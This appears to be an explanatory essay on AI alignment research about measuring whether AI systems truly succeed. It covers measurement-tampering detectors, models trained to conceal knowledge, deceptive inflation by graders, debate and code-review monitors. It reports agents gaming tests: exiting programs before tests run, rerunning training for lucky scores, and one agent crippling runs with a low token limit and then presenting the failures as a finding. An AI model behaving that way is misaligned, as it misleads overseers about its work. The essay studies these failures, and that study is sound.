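Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Developers can score answers only by what they can observe, so an agent that predicts how they will score an answer does as well in training as an honest one. The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce the dishonest agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the model.

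### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested several such methods in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each of their four datasets describes situations with several measurements of the same outcome. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the others they may all be positive even though the outcome did not occur. The detector has no access to the true answers for those examples during training.

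The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for signals inside the models that separated real successes from fake ones. One method trains a detector on cases in which the measurements disagree, which may be failed attempts at tampering, and then applies it to cases in which all the measurements are positive. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to estimate the best achievable result.

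| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really earns its target profit | The disagreement method did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | The disagreement method clearly beat the baselines but stayed well below the best achievable result |
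| Function correctness | Whether a program is right or only passes its tests | No method closed much of the gap, and the baselines beat the more elaborate methods |

Roger and colleagues' summary table shows the four methods close to the best achievable result on the diamond dataset, but their text describes the methods as well short of it. They attribute the poor results on function correctness mainly to the difficulty of the task, since the models struggled to predict even the test results. They also created all the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well the methods would work against an AI that had learned to tamper through training.

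Later work has tried to extract knowledge from models that conceal it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals. The researchers knew the secret, so they could check whether a technique had found it, an advantage missing in the vault example.

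*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to train models when people cannot check the answer. It cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that their internal activity can reveal whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. The model would learn to answer for evaluators of varying quality during training, then answer as if for an ideal one in use. Nobody can supply the ideal evaluator's verdicts during training, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly. The impossibility theorem also applies if the feedback depends only on the model's answers.

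### Do these problems affect current systems?

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement-learning agents mostly could not seriously tamper with their rewards. That is no longer true of agents that write software, such as the model that learned to exit a program before its tests could run. These agents often work on the computer that holds their tests, so they can alter the evidence as easily as they can do the task.

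On the other hand, Ring and Orseau's agents consider every possible plan and maximize a fixed quantity, whereas training reinforces only what a model has tried. Designers can also move the test out of the agent's reach. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, this prevented nearly all successful cheating on one set of tasks and more than half on another. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working as agents become more capable. Isolation is also harder to arrange for a household robot, which works in the same room as its camera.

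The pointers problem may also be milder in practice than in theory. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks appear to contain many concepts people recognize, and that different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. These observations make it more likely that a robot's model has a variable for clean dishes, but a designer must still distinguish it from the variable for dishes that look clean.

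The evidence is weakest for the problem that Christiano and colleagues describe, in which a model internally represents tampering that people cannot detect but reports that nothing is wrong. Researchers have built models that hide facts, but only facts the researchers already knew. Failure to find a case that arises naturally is only weak reassurance, because people would have no independent way to recognize one.

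## Goals that no trusted measure covers

For some goals, nobody has a reliable way to find out whether an AI system has succeeded. A householder who distrusts the kitchen camera can open the cupboard and look, but there is no similar check if they ask the system for a fairer way to share the housework. The effects of a new plan take months to appear, other things change in the meantime, and the family may never agree on whether the plan was fair. Unlike a goal that no finite record can settle, the plan may well succeed or fail within a year, even though nobody can reliably tell which. Research, advice and the design of institutions often have the same problem.

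The system still needs a signal, so someone will supply one, perhaps by asking each family member to rate the plan out of ten that evening.

### Whether a measure matches its name

*Construct validity* is how well a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities such as anxiety, where testers have no accepted standard to compare a test with. Testers instead predict what else should be true if the test measures that quality, and check those predictions.

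If the evening rating measures fairness, it should roughly agree with a diary of who did which jobs, and it shouldn't depend much on how politely the system worded the plan. The family should be more likely to still follow a plan after six months if its rating was high. If someone moves two hours of work a week onto one person without changing the tone of the plan, the rating should fall. Passing these checks doesn't prove the rating is valid. A rating can pass them on ordinary plans but fail once a system searches thousands of plans for the highest score. The designer therefore has to repeat the checks on the plans the search finds.

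*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds many shortcomings. It recommends mapping what benchmarks can and cannot measure, and using measurement theory to connect a benchmark's aims with the world.

### What AI agents achieve with a score

Two studies from August 2026 tested AI systems on safety research, one with a score to guide them and one without. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deception and obeying instructions hidden in data, all of which have public benchmarks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received scores from a separate evaluator and repeated the process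 for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents maximized the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark.

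The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking. The methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen, in most simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are evidence that the failures themselves had become rarer. However, the gains did not carry over when the agents trained against only one benchmark.

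Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers had chosen, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the winning method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a human idea made little difference, because an agent can find a good direction by trying many when a trial takes half an hour.

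### What they achieve without one

A half-hour trial can't show whether a research proposal deserves four months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge such proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that a researcher preferred.

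Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5's scores matched them 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance, including Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the successful agents. Guessing on 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

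The human figure needs care too, because Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. For proposals that answered the same research question, these were the rates at which other researchers agreed with a preference:

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
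| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Experts looking at an ordinary pair of proposals thus agreed about half the time, as would be expected by chance. The last row covers fewer than 20 pairs, so Baig and colleagues added pairs from different questions, which brought the estimate for the benchmark to 77%.

Even a perfect judge would not score 100%, because some labels are wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the labels and the other researchers' scores err independently at the same rate. Agreement of 77% then means each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77), so a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, the labels are less accurate than that.

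Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they disagreed about a factual prediction, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Rereading the proposal corrects a misreading, and later evidence may show whose prediction was right, but researchers who value novelty differently may never agree.

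Some of the models' errors had simpler causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models reasoned briefly.

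*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) produced very different results from TASTE. It measures how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given result on a fixed problem. The model designs the experiments and a separate coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Both benchmarks are meant to measure research taste, but TasteVal gives the model experimental results to learn from, while TASTE requires a judgement before anyone has run an experiment.

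The trend within TasteVal also depends on the measure. Frontier models have doubled their performance about every 3 months since December 2025 when performance is measured by computing saved. The doubling time is 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, when it is measured by the final result.

### Grading real work by hand

Where no benchmark fits, an organization can grade an AI system's work as it would grade an employee's. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported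 these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026) describes the November round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so the index does not capture something that matters in Epoch's work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

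These grades reflect one organization's standards. They also leave out some of the models' successes, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

### Judges who see part of the result

Hand grading depends on what the grader can see. As Lang and colleagues show in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a grader who sees only part of the work can misjudge it in either direction:

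believed value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Training on the grader's approval raises the believed value. Suppose it settles on work that the grader rates at least as highly as the best possible work, although its true value is lower. The equation then leaves only two explanations, which can occur together: the grader overestimates this work more than the best work, or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. An example with invented numbers shows both:

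| Research report | True value | Overestimate | Underestimate | Believed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, briefly explained | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Weaker work that hides a failed experiment | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Work that spends half its effort on reassuring the reader | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The careful report comes last. The third report contains nothing false, so a check for honesty would not catch the loss.

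A designer who knows exactly what the grader sees can sometimes infer the true goal from the feedback. Lang and colleagues proved that in other cases several goals fit the feedback equally well, no matter how much feedback the designer collects.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

A grader who can't judge a whole plan may be able to judge pieces of it. The householder can check whether the hours add up, whether everyone had a say and whether the plan gives anyone a job they cannot do. Similarly, programmers can test a program one function at a time. Rosset and colleagues' judge for web tasks scores a list of criteria, and much of its improvement came from better criteria.

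It is hard to combine judgments of the parts into a judgment of the whole. Epoch's graders found that some work met most requirements, but they still would not accept it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a similar risk when people combine many results from AI agents that do safety research into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. Suppose five studies support the conclusion that it is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 1 in 20.

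Shared errors are likely even if no agent sabotages anything, because the studies share methods, the agents share training data and often the same weights, and the people checking the work share biases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that misjudging these connections can make the overall estimate wrong even if every piece of evidence is right.

### Arguing before a judge

AI systems can also help the judge. In the simplest version, an assistant points out possible flaws and a person checks each one, which is easier than finding them. In *debate*, two systems argue for different answers, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

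The best-known result is from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while two language models argued and quoted from it. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

Few disputes about research proposals can be settled with a quotation, the way a question about a story can. When researchers in a study by Baig and colleagues discussed their disagreements, overall agreement did not rise. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues (2024), found mixed results for debate on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. An AI judge adds biases, such as the preference for its own output that Hong found.

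### Checking how the work was done

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines how the system produced it. For example, a householder who can't tell whether a plan is fair can still check that the system asked everyone and counted everyone's hours.

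Chen and colleagues combined the two. Before each training run, one model read the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data. Another compared the code with the agent's written description, which the agent could not change after seeing the results. A later review of all 1,601 runs found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had trained the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. The code for such a run looks legitimate, so this kind of cheating can be detected only from the history of runs. None of the 39 became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

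An honest process can still lead to a false conclusion, and the record of a long process may be as hard to judge as its result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of changes. Researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions.

### Getting what we can measure

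In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that this imbalance could shape a whole society. AI makes it much easier to reach goals by trying things and measuring what works. That helps police reduce reported crime more than it helps them prevent crime, and it helps an adviser persuade people more than inform them. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it. As the systems become more capable and the world becomes harder to understand, the replacements fail in subtler ways, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. The two August studies fit the first part of this argument, since the same model did well with a score and could not clearly beat chance without one.

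frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, offers a more hopeful view. If AI takes over the measurable tasks, people have more time to decide which measures are worth improving and to design new ones. Carlsmith adds that AI agents can do much of the experimental work of testing and improving methods of evaluation. For example, agents could plant known errors in hundreds of research reports and measure whether debate helps judges find them.

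This reply assumes that people can recognize a good measure. Baig and colleagues' experts faced a similar judgement, and on ordinary pairs of proposals they agreed only about half the time. The reply also assumes that there is enough time. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures appear only after days of work and an agent can't try 150 remedies for those in a weekend.
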